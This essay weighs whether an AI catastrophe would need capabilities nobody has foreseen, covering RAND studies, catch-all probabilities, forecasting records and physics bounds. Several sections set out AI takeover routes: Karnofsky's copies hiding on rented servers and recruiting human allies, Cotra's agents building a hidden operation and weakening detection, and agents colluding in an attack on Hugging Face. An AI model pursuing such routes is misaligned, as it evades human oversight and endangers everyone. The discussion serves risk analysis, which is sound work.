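An AI may have a practical reason to keep people alive. Its computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people provide nearly all of these. People also mine the metals, run the chip factories and repair the power lines. RAND researchers considered an AI that used drones to spread a pathogen, and concluded that the infrastructure it now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

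An AI that wanted to go on operating would therefore have to keep people until it had machines to replace them. Building those machines would take time, and robots running mines and power stations would be hard to hide. A new technology might remove the need for people, and nanotechnology is the usual example. This dependence is probably the best reason to think that sudden extinction requires an unforeseen capability, because an AI that still needed people would have limited use for known weapons, even if it had all of them.

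An AI that doesn't care about its own survival is a partial exception. It might release a pathogen knowing that its computers would soon stop. But in RAND's analysis the initial attack would leave isolated survivors, and something would have to keep working long enough to kill them. If the AI stopped running when civilisation collapsed, some people would probably survive.

An AI also would not have to replace the whole economy at once. It might need only enough power and robots to maintain a small fraction of the world's computers, and it could use existing chips while it rebuilt. It is uncertain how small this base could be, because modern chips depend on very long supply chains and a small base might be unable to replace a part that only one factory in the world made. But an AI with thousands of data centres to strip for parts could probably delay that problem for some time.

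The bigger weakness of the dependence argument is that people may build their own replacements. Companies want robots that can run warehouses and factories, and would deploy them openly to save money. An AI could help with this for years, behaving well while it waited. Its dependence on people would then only delay extinction, and no step would require a technology that people had failed to imagine.

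An AI that needed people could still rule them, as human rulers have always depended on their subjects' labour. It could keep engineers at work by threats or payment, so its dependence on them gives much less protection against loss of control than against extinction.

### Winning by numbers

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity by ordinary means even if it were no more intelligent than people. He imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. His figures come from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and are based on such a system arriving around 2036.

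Training an AI takes much more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computers that trained the system could therefore run copies of it for a combined 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each.

That would be over a thousand times the number of people who work at Intel or Google, over a hundred times the number in the American armed forces (including reserves), and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computation, so Karnofsky thinks there could soon be billions. He compares the situation to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

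Karnofsky thinks AIs would find places to run where people would struggle to switch the computers off. They might recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property for them, or make it look as though a company's machines were doing their usual work. In these places they could make money, develop weapons and infiltrate other computer systems. If AIs were already operating military drones, they might be able to defend some territory. He also expects attempts to limit the number of AIs to leave a lot of spare computing power in the world, which a single escaped system could use to copy itself.

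Karnofsky's calculation shows that numbers could give AIs a serious advantage, but they would need more than numbers to win. He assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with one another, and leaves the reasons for later essays. Three hundred million copies of one system might also share blind spots, so a trick that fooled one could fool them all. For physical work they would need human allies or robots, which raises the problem of dependence again. The scenario is most convincing if people have already given AIs a large part of the economy to run.

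Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so his argument is more about takeover than extinction. It raises the probability that an unsurvivable outcome comes by a foreseen route. The conclusion is also weaker if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that humanity would lose even without anything as powerful as nanotechnology.

### How many people a takeover would kill

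Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive in expectation. He puts the chance of literal extinction, if AIs took over, at about 25 per cent. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

He builds the 25 per cent from three causes. He gives a 15 per cent chance that AIs kill everyone as a side effect of industrial expansion, for instance by boiling the oceans or taking the planet apart for materials. He adds about 4 per cent for AIs that want people dead, and about 5 per cent for AIs that kill to win or keep power. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. Expected deaths are then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half of humanity.

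The survivors live mostly because sparing them would take an AI little time and few resources. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them. It might also expect a reward for doing so from someone else, such as an alien civilisation it met later. He thinks there is roughly a 70 per cent chance that such small motivations exist and are enough. One commenter on the post puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would make extinction far more likely.

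Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees about intermediate death tolls and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also thinks that defences such as hospitals and armies tend to hold until they fail suddenly. He expects about 89 per cent of people to die if AIs take over. The argument is plausible for a takeover that people can still resist, but in Greenblatt's scenario the AI already has effectively all the power, so the survivors may have no means of fighting.

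On Greenblatt's numbers, three in four takeovers would leave some people alive, but by the definition used here all of them would still be unsurvivable if people could never regain their freedom. In his account, the most likely cause of extinction is industry, which people have already foreseen. It would follow whether the AI had won with an army of ordinary robots or with technology nobody had imagined, so even if the AI needed an unforeseen capability to win, it might not need one to cause extinction.

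This is also where he differs most from RAND, which considered extinction implausible unless somebody intended it. RAND studied attacks with nuclear weapons, pathogens and gases, each of which would require a deliberate effort to reach the last survivors. An AI that rebuilt the planet's surface for its own purposes could kill those survivors without intending extinction. Intent therefore seems necessary for the attacks RAND studied, but not for every route to extinction.

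### Whether anyone could stop it in time

Many people who doubt that AI will cause extinction would accept that it will lead to inventions nobody expects. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), the researcher Jonathan Welburn predicts a series of innovations, including many "that we won't be able to imagine". He compares AI to electricity and the printing press, and his worst case is an extreme concentration of wealth and power, which he thinks would probably be temporary. Premise 2 also requires that at least one of the unexpected inventions let its owner defeat everyone else.

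Premise 3 is that an AI could discover such a capability, test it, build whatever the capability requires and use it before anybody intervened. People could notice at any of these stages. A capability that needed only a few hours of computation would be very hard to catch, whereas one that needed a new kind of factory might attract attention for months. We can't tell which is more typical of unforeseen capabilities.

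Defenders may also have advanced AI, and a friendly AI about as capable as the rogue system might be the first to discover something people had not foreseen. Governments and large companies would normally have more computers and laboratories than a rogue system, so their AIs could search more widely. If many developers were at about the same level, a lone AI would struggle to keep a decisive discovery to itself.

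Karnofsky answers that this balance of power fails if the defenders' AIs side with the attacker. The outcome then depends on how many AIs there are compared with humans, and how resources are divided between them. The defence therefore relies on people having AIs they can trust. It may also require them to act on advice they can't check. A defending AI might warn that a harmless-looking device was a weapon that worked by unknown physics, and its owners would be like the medieval householder with the blueprint for an air conditioner. They might have only hours to decide whether to believe the warning, and a hostile AI could issue a similar one to make them destroy something useful.

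An attacker may not need new physics to surprise its overseers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation group METR, found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation exchanged messages through a shared software store, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hacking techniques were familiar, but nobody had expected the agents to cooperate on this scale. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, at least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

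In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra describes how a takeover might begin inside an AI company. A group of agents would first establish a hidden operation on the company's computers. It would recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could come to control the development of future systems. By then governments and armies might depend on those systems, and the group could seize power by force. In August 2026 she thought frontier agents would probably be able to complete the first step within six months.

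A group that can complete the first step is still far from taking over. The later steps require the company to keep supplying computers and handing over work throughout, and a single thorough investigation could end the plan. But the scenario doesn't depend on any technology that people haven't conceived. If Cotra is right about how hard such a group would be to detect, that is a reason to assign foreseen routes a larger share of the risk.

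Time to prepare could matter more to defenders than knowing exactly what to expect. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised an imaginary American president during a cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were behind the attack and were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide. Participants wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan to be in place before such a crisis.

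An exercise like this can't show that the preparations people think they would need would actually work. But some of them don't require anyone to predict the attack. A hospital with its own generator can keep running no matter what brought down the grid, and an isolated food store is useful after many different disasters. This kind of general resilience makes premise 3 harder to satisfy for any unforeseen capability that works by disrupting the systems people rely on. It would help much less against a capability that turned the defenders against their own side, or one that could destroy the generators and food stores as easily as the grid.

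## Estimating the probability of dangers nobody has thought of

Estimating how much of the risk comes from unforeseen capabilities requires putting a probability on a danger without knowing what it is. Engineers face a smaller version of this problem when they list the ways a machine might fail, and they usually add a line marked "other". Philosophers of science call this a catch-all, the hypothesis that the truth is something not on the list. Any list of ways an AI could cause an unsurvivable outcome needs a catch-all, because nobody can be certain the list is complete.

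### Why the usual calculation fails

The probabilities of a full set of competing hypotheses must add up to one. If the listed hypotheses are H1 to Hn and the catch-all is C, then

P(H1) + … + P(Hn) + P(C) = 1

When some evidence E arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the catch-all:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

The difficulty is estimating P(E | C), the chance of seeing this evidence if the truth is something nobody has thought of. People can say how surprising the evidence would be under a definite hypothesis, but not under "something else", because it makes no definite predictions to compare with the evidence.

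Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 60 per cent chance of disease A, a 30 per cent chance of disease B and a 10 per cent chance of something else. A blood test then gives a result seen in 2 per cent of patients with A and 1 per cent of patients with B. The doctor can work out that A is now four times as likely as B, because 0.6 × 0.02 is four times 0.3 × 0.01. But the new probability of "something else" depends on how often unknown diseases produce the same result. It falls to about 6 per cent if they produce it 1 per cent of the time, and rises to about 77 per cent if they produce it half the time.

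The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that scientists avoid the problem by comparing only the theories they have, as the doctor can with A and B. This is often enough for choosing between theories, but it doesn't help with the argument from unknown unknowns, which is about how probable the catch-all is compared with everything else.

### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have good reason to give the catch-all a large probability. They often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among the candidates. Stanford finds that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fit the evidence they had and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, explained heredity by supposing that cells all over the body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive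 organs. According to Stanford, he never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material. If earlier scientists overlooked such possibilities, present ones are probably overlooking some too.

One of the main replies is that far more people now work on any important scientific question, with better instruments and more varied training, so a possibility that one Victorian naturalist missed is less likely to escape all of them. Stanford has answered that modern funding and peer review may make scientists more conservative by rewarding projects that colleagues already find plausible. Both effects seem real, and it's hard to say which is larger.

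Even if Stanford is right, a theory nobody has thought of would not necessarily lead to a weapon nobody has thought of. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but the two give almost the same prediction for where a cannonball will land. Nuclear physics, however, made it possible to destroy a city with one bomb. Stanford's argument supports reserving substantial probability for scientific theories nobody has thought of, but only some of those theories would give anyone a decisive advantage.

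### Lists with missing branches

People also tend to neglect whatever a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. They describe the design and results in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

The full diagram had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many of the delays belonged to each branch. Ninety-three students saw the full diagram, and two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw versions missing three of the named branches. All participants read in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

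Leaving the ignition out of the diagram doesn't make ignition faults less likely, so the groups who saw the shorter diagrams should have moved all the probability from the missing branches into "all other problems". The psychologists later repeated the test on professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Participants | Missing branches | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" after full adjustment | "Other" as judged |
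|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Participants gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches still shown. When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed, the students' estimate for the battery rose from 26 to 43 per cent. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought cars were less likely to fail to start.

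Slovic and colleagues considered the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, but the mechanics did a little better. They moved about 41 per cent of the missing share into "other", while students who saw the same shortened diagram moved 16 per cent. Only 29 mechanics took part, however. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about a subject made a smaller error but still didn't adjust fully. This offers little reassurance about AI risk, because nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence.

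Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the error. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure where one branch ends and another begins, or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the important causes. That trust is fairly sensible, and trusting a well-known list of AI dangers may be too.

The experiment compared different groups' estimates with each other, not with records of why cars fail to start, so it doesn't show that people's catch-alls are always too small. Perhaps the people who saw the full diagram overrated rare causes because the diagram listed them.

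### How examples inflate a total

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler put forward a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event it describes. Each description has some amount of support, roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

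where s stands for support. "Unpacking" a hypothesis means replacing a general description with a list of the particular cases it covers. This tends to increase its support, because the list reminds people of cases they had overlooked or makes those cases seem more important. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", though the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

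People might take the longer wording as a hint from the researcher. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked participants to look at the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit gave no hint about the answer, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

The three stand-ins for unforeseen capabilities could have the same effect. Suppose a person assigns a support of 8 to the foreseen routes and 2 to "something nobody has thought of". They will judge the probability of the unforeseen to be 2/10, or 20 per cent. If a writer then illustrates the unforeseen with mental exploits, computing speedups and nanotechnology, each with a support of 2, its total support becomes 6. Its judged probability rises to 6/14, or 43 per cent, even if the person has learned nothing new about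 any of the three. Describing ten kinds of cyberattack, which is a foreseen route, could lower the figure again.

Vivid details make this worse. Slovic and colleagues found that people thought murder killed about as many Americans as strokes did, when strokes killed about 11 times as many. They also warn that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Their example is the early debate about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Researchers raised the remote possibility that a new organism might escape and cause harm, and many people soon forgot that the danger was hypothetical.

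In *For FAI*, a LessWrong discussion about whether people who worry about AI should mention molecular nanotechnology, one participant complains that nanotechnology is a "burdensome detail". An AI winning by using nanotechnology can't be more probable than an AI winning by any means, even if the more detailed story is easier to believe. Another participant replies that there are a dozen technologies an AI might use, so the chance that at least one works is pretty high.

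The chance that at least one of several technologies works depends on how they are related. If there are twelve and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of working, the chance is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72 per cent. But all twelve might depend on the same condition, such as whether an AI can do years of laboratory work in secret. In the extreme case, they would all succeed or fail together, and the chance would be only 10 per cent.

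### Counting the kinds seen only once

Statisticians do have a way to estimate the probability of something they have never seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If somebody has made N observations, and n1 kinds of thing have turned up exactly once, then

probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ n1 / N

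Suppose a naturalist catches 40 moths, and 12 species appear only once. The estimated chance that the next moth belongs to a species not yet caught is 12/40, or 30 per cent.

This works because any of the 40 moths could have been the last one caught. Each of 12 moths is the only one of its species in the collection, so it would have counted as a new species if the naturalist had caught it last. A collection with many species seen only once is probably far from complete.

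An analyst can't reliably calculate the catch-all the same way from a count of past technological surprises, because the method assumes that each observation is an independent draw from a fixed pool. Inventions aren't independent, because one can make others possible, as the transistor did. The pool also changes, and a superintelligence would presumably change it more than anything has before.

The answer also depends on how people sort inventions into kinds. Moths sort fairly naturally into species, but it isn't clear whether fission bombs and hydrogen bombs are one kind of weapon or two. If the naturalist grouped the 12 species caught only once into four families of three moths each, and no other family appeared only once, the estimate from the same moths would fall from 0.3 to zero.

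Even a reliable estimate would give only the chance that the next invention was of a new kind, and most new kinds of invention don't let their owner defeat humanity. The relevant observations would be AI takeovers, but there have been none, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

A narrower use seems more promising. Companies that test AI systems could record each harmful behaviour they find and count how many kinds have appeared only once. If a high proportion of the kinds had appeared only once, the list would probably be badly incomplete for systems like the ones tested. The proportion would be a much weaker guide to a system far more capable than those.

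### Toby Ord's one in thirty

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that human-made risks nobody has foreseen have about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. He gives engineered pandemics the same chance, AI with the wrong goals 1 in 10, and all risks together 1 in 6.

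Ord reached the figure by judgement. He argues that if the scientific establishment of 1930 had listed the existential risks of the next hundred years, it would have missed most of those in his book. He sees no slowdown since then in the discovery or creation of such risks. Humanity's power is still growing quickly, so he expects some of the new risks to be serious.

This is a fair reason to think present lists are incomplete, but it doesn't show that the probability is 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 300. The dangers that people in 1930 would have missed haven't destroyed humanity so far. Ord cautions, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, that his numbers are not objective or precise and are meant to show the right order of magnitude. In the book he adds that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put this one anywhere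 from 1 in 10 to 1 in 90.

His 1 in 30 also measures a different risk from the one in the argument about AI. It covers other technologies that people haven't foreseen, whereas an AI that killed everyone with an unimagined weapon would presumably count towards his 1 in 10 for AI. The 1 in 30 is roughly a fifth of his total, so even someone who takes unforeseen dangers this seriously can attribute most of the risk to things people have named.

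It is easier to put an upper limit on the risk from natural dangers, including ones nobody has identified. In the interview published as Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, Ord says it is quite easy to show that the natural background risk of extinction is below about 1 in 1,000 per century. Our species has lasted roughly 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1 in 100 each century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. At 1 in 1,000, it would have been about 13 per cent. This calculation doesn't require a list of the dangers, but it does require a long record. Ord points out that humanity has had the power to threaten its own survival only since it developed nuclear weapons.

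### The record of technological foresight

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By the end of 1942 a reactor was running in Chicago. Rutherford was right that the method he knew, firing particles at atoms, used far more energy than it released. But he did not know that uranium nuclei can split, which nobody discovered until 1938.

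Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives a later example. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. The plan was to destroy a city by bringing together two lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry. Nielsen doesn't blame Leahy's mistake on a lack of imagination, because the plan sounds absurd to anyone who doesn't know a good deal of modern physics.

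But H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, more than thirty years before Hiroshima, so an unusually open-minded list of future dangers in 1930 could have included them, even though nobody had yet discovered the facts needed to build one. Historians could use this case as evidence either that experts miss what is coming or that someone usually thinks of it.

People foresaw other inventions in more detail. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic mathematics of space rockets in 1903, more than half a century before anyone reached orbit. In 1945 Arthur C. Clarke described how satellites that stay above one point on the Earth could relay broadcasts, and engineers had one working by 1964.

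People remember striking successes and failures of prediction and forget the rest, so such cases can't show how common either is. Richard Albright (2002) made a more systematic check in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* He asked experts to review 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. The experts judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, though about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. This measures how often items on a list fail to happen. To estimate the probability of a catch-all category for unlisted dangers, someone would have to start from the important inventions of the period and count how many the list had missed.

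Recent forecasts about AI have underestimated its progress. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system did so in July 2025. This is good evidence that forecasters can badly underestimate the speed of AI progress, but weak evidence about unforeseen capabilities, because the achievement was a known unknown that the organisers had written a question about.

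### The aliens objection

The early LessWrong dispute was partly about where to give money. The sceptic wanted to compare AI with other threats before deciding whether research on it deserved donations, and for that comparison he needed to know what an AI could do.

His opponent objected to going through an AI's techniques one at a time. He argued that a chimpanzee could list every way it imagined humans might attack, find an answer to each and conclude that humans were harmless. He wanted instead to compare levels of intelligence and look at what happened when a more intelligent species met a less intelligent one. He made the same point with his story about Drexler's early death. Although analysts in that world couldn't be blamed for leaving out an idea they had never heard of, their method should have allowed for missing ideas.

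If Drexler had died early, the idea of nanotechnology might only have come later, since Richard Feynman had forecast extreme miniaturisation in 1959. A world without the inventor of a weapon could also lack the person who would have invented a defence. Still, the criticism of the method seems right, because a list of dangers with no catch-all category in effect gives any danger left off it a probability of zero.

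The sceptic compared the argument to belief in aliens. A believer who was told there was no sign of aliens could answer that they might be hiding or using unknown methods of communication. The sceptic thought it was no different to say that an AI without nanotechnology might use something nobody had thought of.

His opponent agreed that superintelligent aliens might well have unknown ways to destroy humanity. But anyone who wanted people to prepare for them would also have to explain why the aliens were likely to arrive soon and what people could do about it. He thought both questions had answers for AI, since researchers were making progress towards building it and could try to make it benevolent, but he knew of none for aliens.

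The reply works because it separates two probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(a hostile agent appears) × P(it has a decisive means, if it appears)

Suppose hostile aliens and a hostile superintelligence would each have a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by some unknown means. If the chance that hostile aliens arrive this century is one in a million, the chance of a catastrophe caused by them is one in two million. If the chance of a hostile superintelligence is 10 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe caused by it is 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the appeal to unknown means can be equally strong in both cases and still lead to very different conclusions.

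The sceptic's objection does usefully limit what unknown unknowns can show. They can be a reason to think that a hostile superintelligence would find a way to win, but they can't show that somebody will build one, that it will be hostile or that it will have time to act. If someone answers every doubt about those steps with "you can't rule it out", the same argument would work just as well for danger from aliens.

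Another author on the forum questions whether an AI would have the means. The author answers the common claim that nobody knows what a superintelligence might come up with by pointing out that the superintelligence doesn't know at the start either. The author compares intelligence to a searchlight and suggests that the distance between discoveries may grow faster than the light's brightness. Great discoveries have also depended on luck. A commenter replied that evolution produced intelligence by trial and error, and that an AI could use the same method faster. It could do so for problems it can simulate, but physical experiments may be much harder to speed up.

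### Pascal's mugging

Some critics compare the appeal to unknown dangers to Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, a stranger demands money and promises an enormous reward or threatens enormous harm. The victim thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stranger can keep raising the stakes until even a minute probability seems to justify paying. This suggests that something is wrong with making decisions by multiplying probabilities by stakes.

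The comparison is unfair to someone who gives reasons for a probability of a few per cent, but fair to someone whose only reason is that nobody can prove the probability is zero. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 30 chance of extinction means about 270 million expected deaths, and few people would call worrying about that a trick. A chance of one in ten billion means less than one expected death. To argue that this still outweighs other problems, someone would have to count enormous numbers of future people, and would then be relying on the stakes as the mugger does.

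Unknown dangers can also exist on both sides of a decision. Another participant in the LessWrong dispute argued that a friendly superintelligence would reduce nearly every other threat to humanity. If so, delaying AI might leave people exposed to an unforeseen danger that it could have prevented. The two sides aren't necessarily equal, but an appeal to unknown dangers can't settle whether to build AI.

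### What evidence could lower the estimate

The claim that some decisive capability exists is strictly unfalsifiable. One example would prove it, but no search could rule it out. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that this is true of every claim that something exists, without saying where or when.

Nielsen says an example is hard to provide because any path to catastrophe that people can describe in detail didn't take superhuman intelligence to find. A convincing description might also lead people to block the path, and many would sensibly avoid publishing one. He accepts that asking for details is reasonable. When Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they had specific claims about which materials would work and why. Nielsen suspects that people who can't ask for such details fall back on intuitions from their training. Physicists, unlike most economists,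 have a feel for how much hidden potential matter may have.

No observation could refute the claim outright, but some could make it less likely. People can divide "something else" into narrower possibilities that do make predictions, and physical bounds can rule some of these out. Another possibility is that a small group could do catastrophic damage by simple, cheap methods, which Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin". If there were many easy recipes, people would probably have found one by now, and Nielsen says that none is known. This is some evidence against the easiest recipes, but it is weaker than it seems, because if someone had found one and killed everyone with it, nobody would be left to record it.

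Researchers could also test lists of dangers written in advance. Before releasing a new AI system, a panel could write down every kind of harmful behaviour it expected and seal the list. If, year after year, nearly everything that later went wrong was on such lists, people should have more confidence in them.

A more direct test would be to have capable AIs search for new kinds of attack under close supervision. Suppose someone thinks unforeseen capabilities are equally likely to be common, with each search having a 30 per cent chance of finding one, or rare, with a 2 per cent chance. Ten searches that found nothing would reduce the probability that they are common from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent.

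But the AIs doing the searching would be weaker than the superintelligence people are worried about. If each search had only a 5 per cent chance of success, even in a world full of such capabilities, the same ten failures would reduce the probability only from 50 per cent to 42. The result would also mean little if an AI could find something and not report it.

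## What known physics rules out

Some physical laws rule out a result no matter what method is used, so physics can remove part of the catch-all at once, while testing for new kinds of attack can only lower its probability gradually. How much physics removes depends on where a surprise would come from.

### Three sources of surprise

One source is the discovery of new fundamental laws, such as those of nuclear physics, which made the atomic bomb possible.

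Another is new engineering based on known physical laws. The Soviet engineers who launched the first satellite in 1957 used mechanics more than two centuries old.

Undiscovered facts about complicated systems, such as cells and brains, can also surprise people. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a laboratory dish. Penicillin, the substance responsible, obeys the laws of chemistry, but no chemist could have worked out from them that a mould would make it.

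Arbital's historical argument for strong uncontainability is that every generation so far has lacked important facts about nature. The argument doesn't distinguish unknown physical laws from other unknown facts. If physicists already know the laws that matter at ordinary energies, future surprises will have to come from engineering and from complicated systems.

### Carroll's argument that the everyday laws are known

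Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that physicists do know those laws. Carroll, a physicist, calls them the Core Theory. It combines the Standard Model, which describes the known particles and every force except gravity, with Einstein's theory of gravity for places where gravity is weak. In outline, his argument is:

1. Everyday matter obeys an effective field theory, meaning one that describes particles and forces accurately below some energy, whatever happens above it.
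2. The Core Theory is such a theory, and it agrees with every experiment at everyday energies.
3. It could be incomplete in only two ways. The known particles and forces might behave differently from its predictions, or there might be unknown ones.
4. Experiments, together with the structure of the theory, leave no room for either to have a noticeable effect on everyday matter.
5. So there is good reason to think that the laws underlying everyday matter are completely known.

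Physicists measure the energy of single particles in electronvolts (eV). Breaking the bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV, and the fusion of two heavy forms of hydrogen releases about 18 million eV. Carroll sets the top of the everyday range at 10^9 eV, above the energies of nuclear reactions. Accelerators have tested the Core Theory up to about 10^11 eV, a hundred times higher.

An effective field theory has a built-in energy limit, and well below that limit the effects of unknown high-energy physics become tiny. A typical correction is proportional to (E/Λ)^2, where E is the energy of the process and Λ is the limit. For a chemical reaction at 10 eV and a limit of 10^11 eV, this is (10^−10)^2, or one part in 10^20. Carroll assumes that the number multiplying (E/Λ)^2 is neither huge nor tiny, as is the case in theories where physicists can calculate it. Older theories didn't specify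 the range where they applied. Astronomers could test Newton's law of gravity on the planets, but nothing in the law showed whether it would fail for strong gravity, weak gravity or fast objects.

Accelerators should already have produced any unknown particles that could matter. If a new particle can bounce off electrons, then collisions between electrons and their antiparticles can create it, and the likelihoods of the two processes are related (crossing symmetry). Experimenters at CERN used the decays of a heavy particle, the Z boson, to count the kinds of neutrino. They got 2.984 ± 0.008, and physicists already knew of three. This rules out any unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10^10 eV that interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Even neutrinos interact so rarely that, of the roughly 10^21 that pass through a person in a lifetime, only about one affects an atom. Heavier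 particles might exist, but astronomical measurements limit them to about three per litre if each has a mass of 10^11 eV.

A new force with a range of more than a tenth of a millimetre would have to be weaker than gravity, and the gravity between two people is far too weak for either to notice. At a thousandth of a millimetre, experiments have not ruled out a force a billion times stronger than gravity, but such a force would still be only 10^−27 times as strong as electromagnetism.

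Carroll's claim doesn't cover dark matter, black holes or the early universe. He also says that understanding particles doesn't help much with psychology or economics, and that he is offering good reasons, not a proof. He acknowledges that his argument doesn't rule out a force that depends on how particles fit together, which a human brain might produce and a cantaloupe might not. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully, though he sees little reason to.

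A serious objection concerns premise 1. Physicists trust effective field theories partly because calculations show that many possible high-energy theories would look nearly the same at low energies, so it seems not to matter which is true. According to *Challenges to Effective Realism*, the philosopher Laura Ruetsche worries that these calculations may not include every possible theory. If they leave out the true one, they don't show how it would look at low energies. This is Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives again. *Renormalization Group Realism* (2022) argues that appealing to these calculations only makes such doubts "retreat a level". In *A Problem of Scale* (2025), Ruetsche also questions a step in which theorists rescale quantities to remove their units, asking whether anyone can infer facts about the physical world from what makes a calculation convenient.

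The objection is strongest for conditions nobody has tested. A theory that physicists haven't thought of would still have to match all existing measurements of ordinary matter, which leaves few places where it could make a useful difference. Carroll says the pion, discovered in 1947, was arguably the last new particle or force to find a technological use. Any particles still to be found would probably either decay almost at once or pass through matter without effect. A superintelligence might find a new law it could use, but this seems the least likely of the three sources to produce a decisive capability.

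### Where known laws leave room

The known laws of physics permit hydrogen bombs and cells that copy themselves, so an AI could be extremely dangerous without discovering new laws. People also tend to mistake their simplified models for physical laws. One question in Yudkowsky's quiz show is about a computer program that has been proved never to write to a certain part of memory. The proof assumes that the transistors behave in the usual simple way. But in an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some memory cells so rapidly that electrical interference changes the contents of neighbouring cells. The attack can work even if the proof has no logical errors, because the proof left out the interference.

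Engineering can produce many surprises, but engineers can often check an unfamiliar design by calculation, as Tsiolkovsky did for space rockets. They can seldom do this for complicated systems. A reviewer who knew every law of physics and the exact formula of a new molecule might still not know whether it would stop a person's heart, because nobody can solve the equations for a whole body. If an AI's plans depend on facts that people don't know, those facts will most likely be about biology or psychology, though the AI would have to discover them first.

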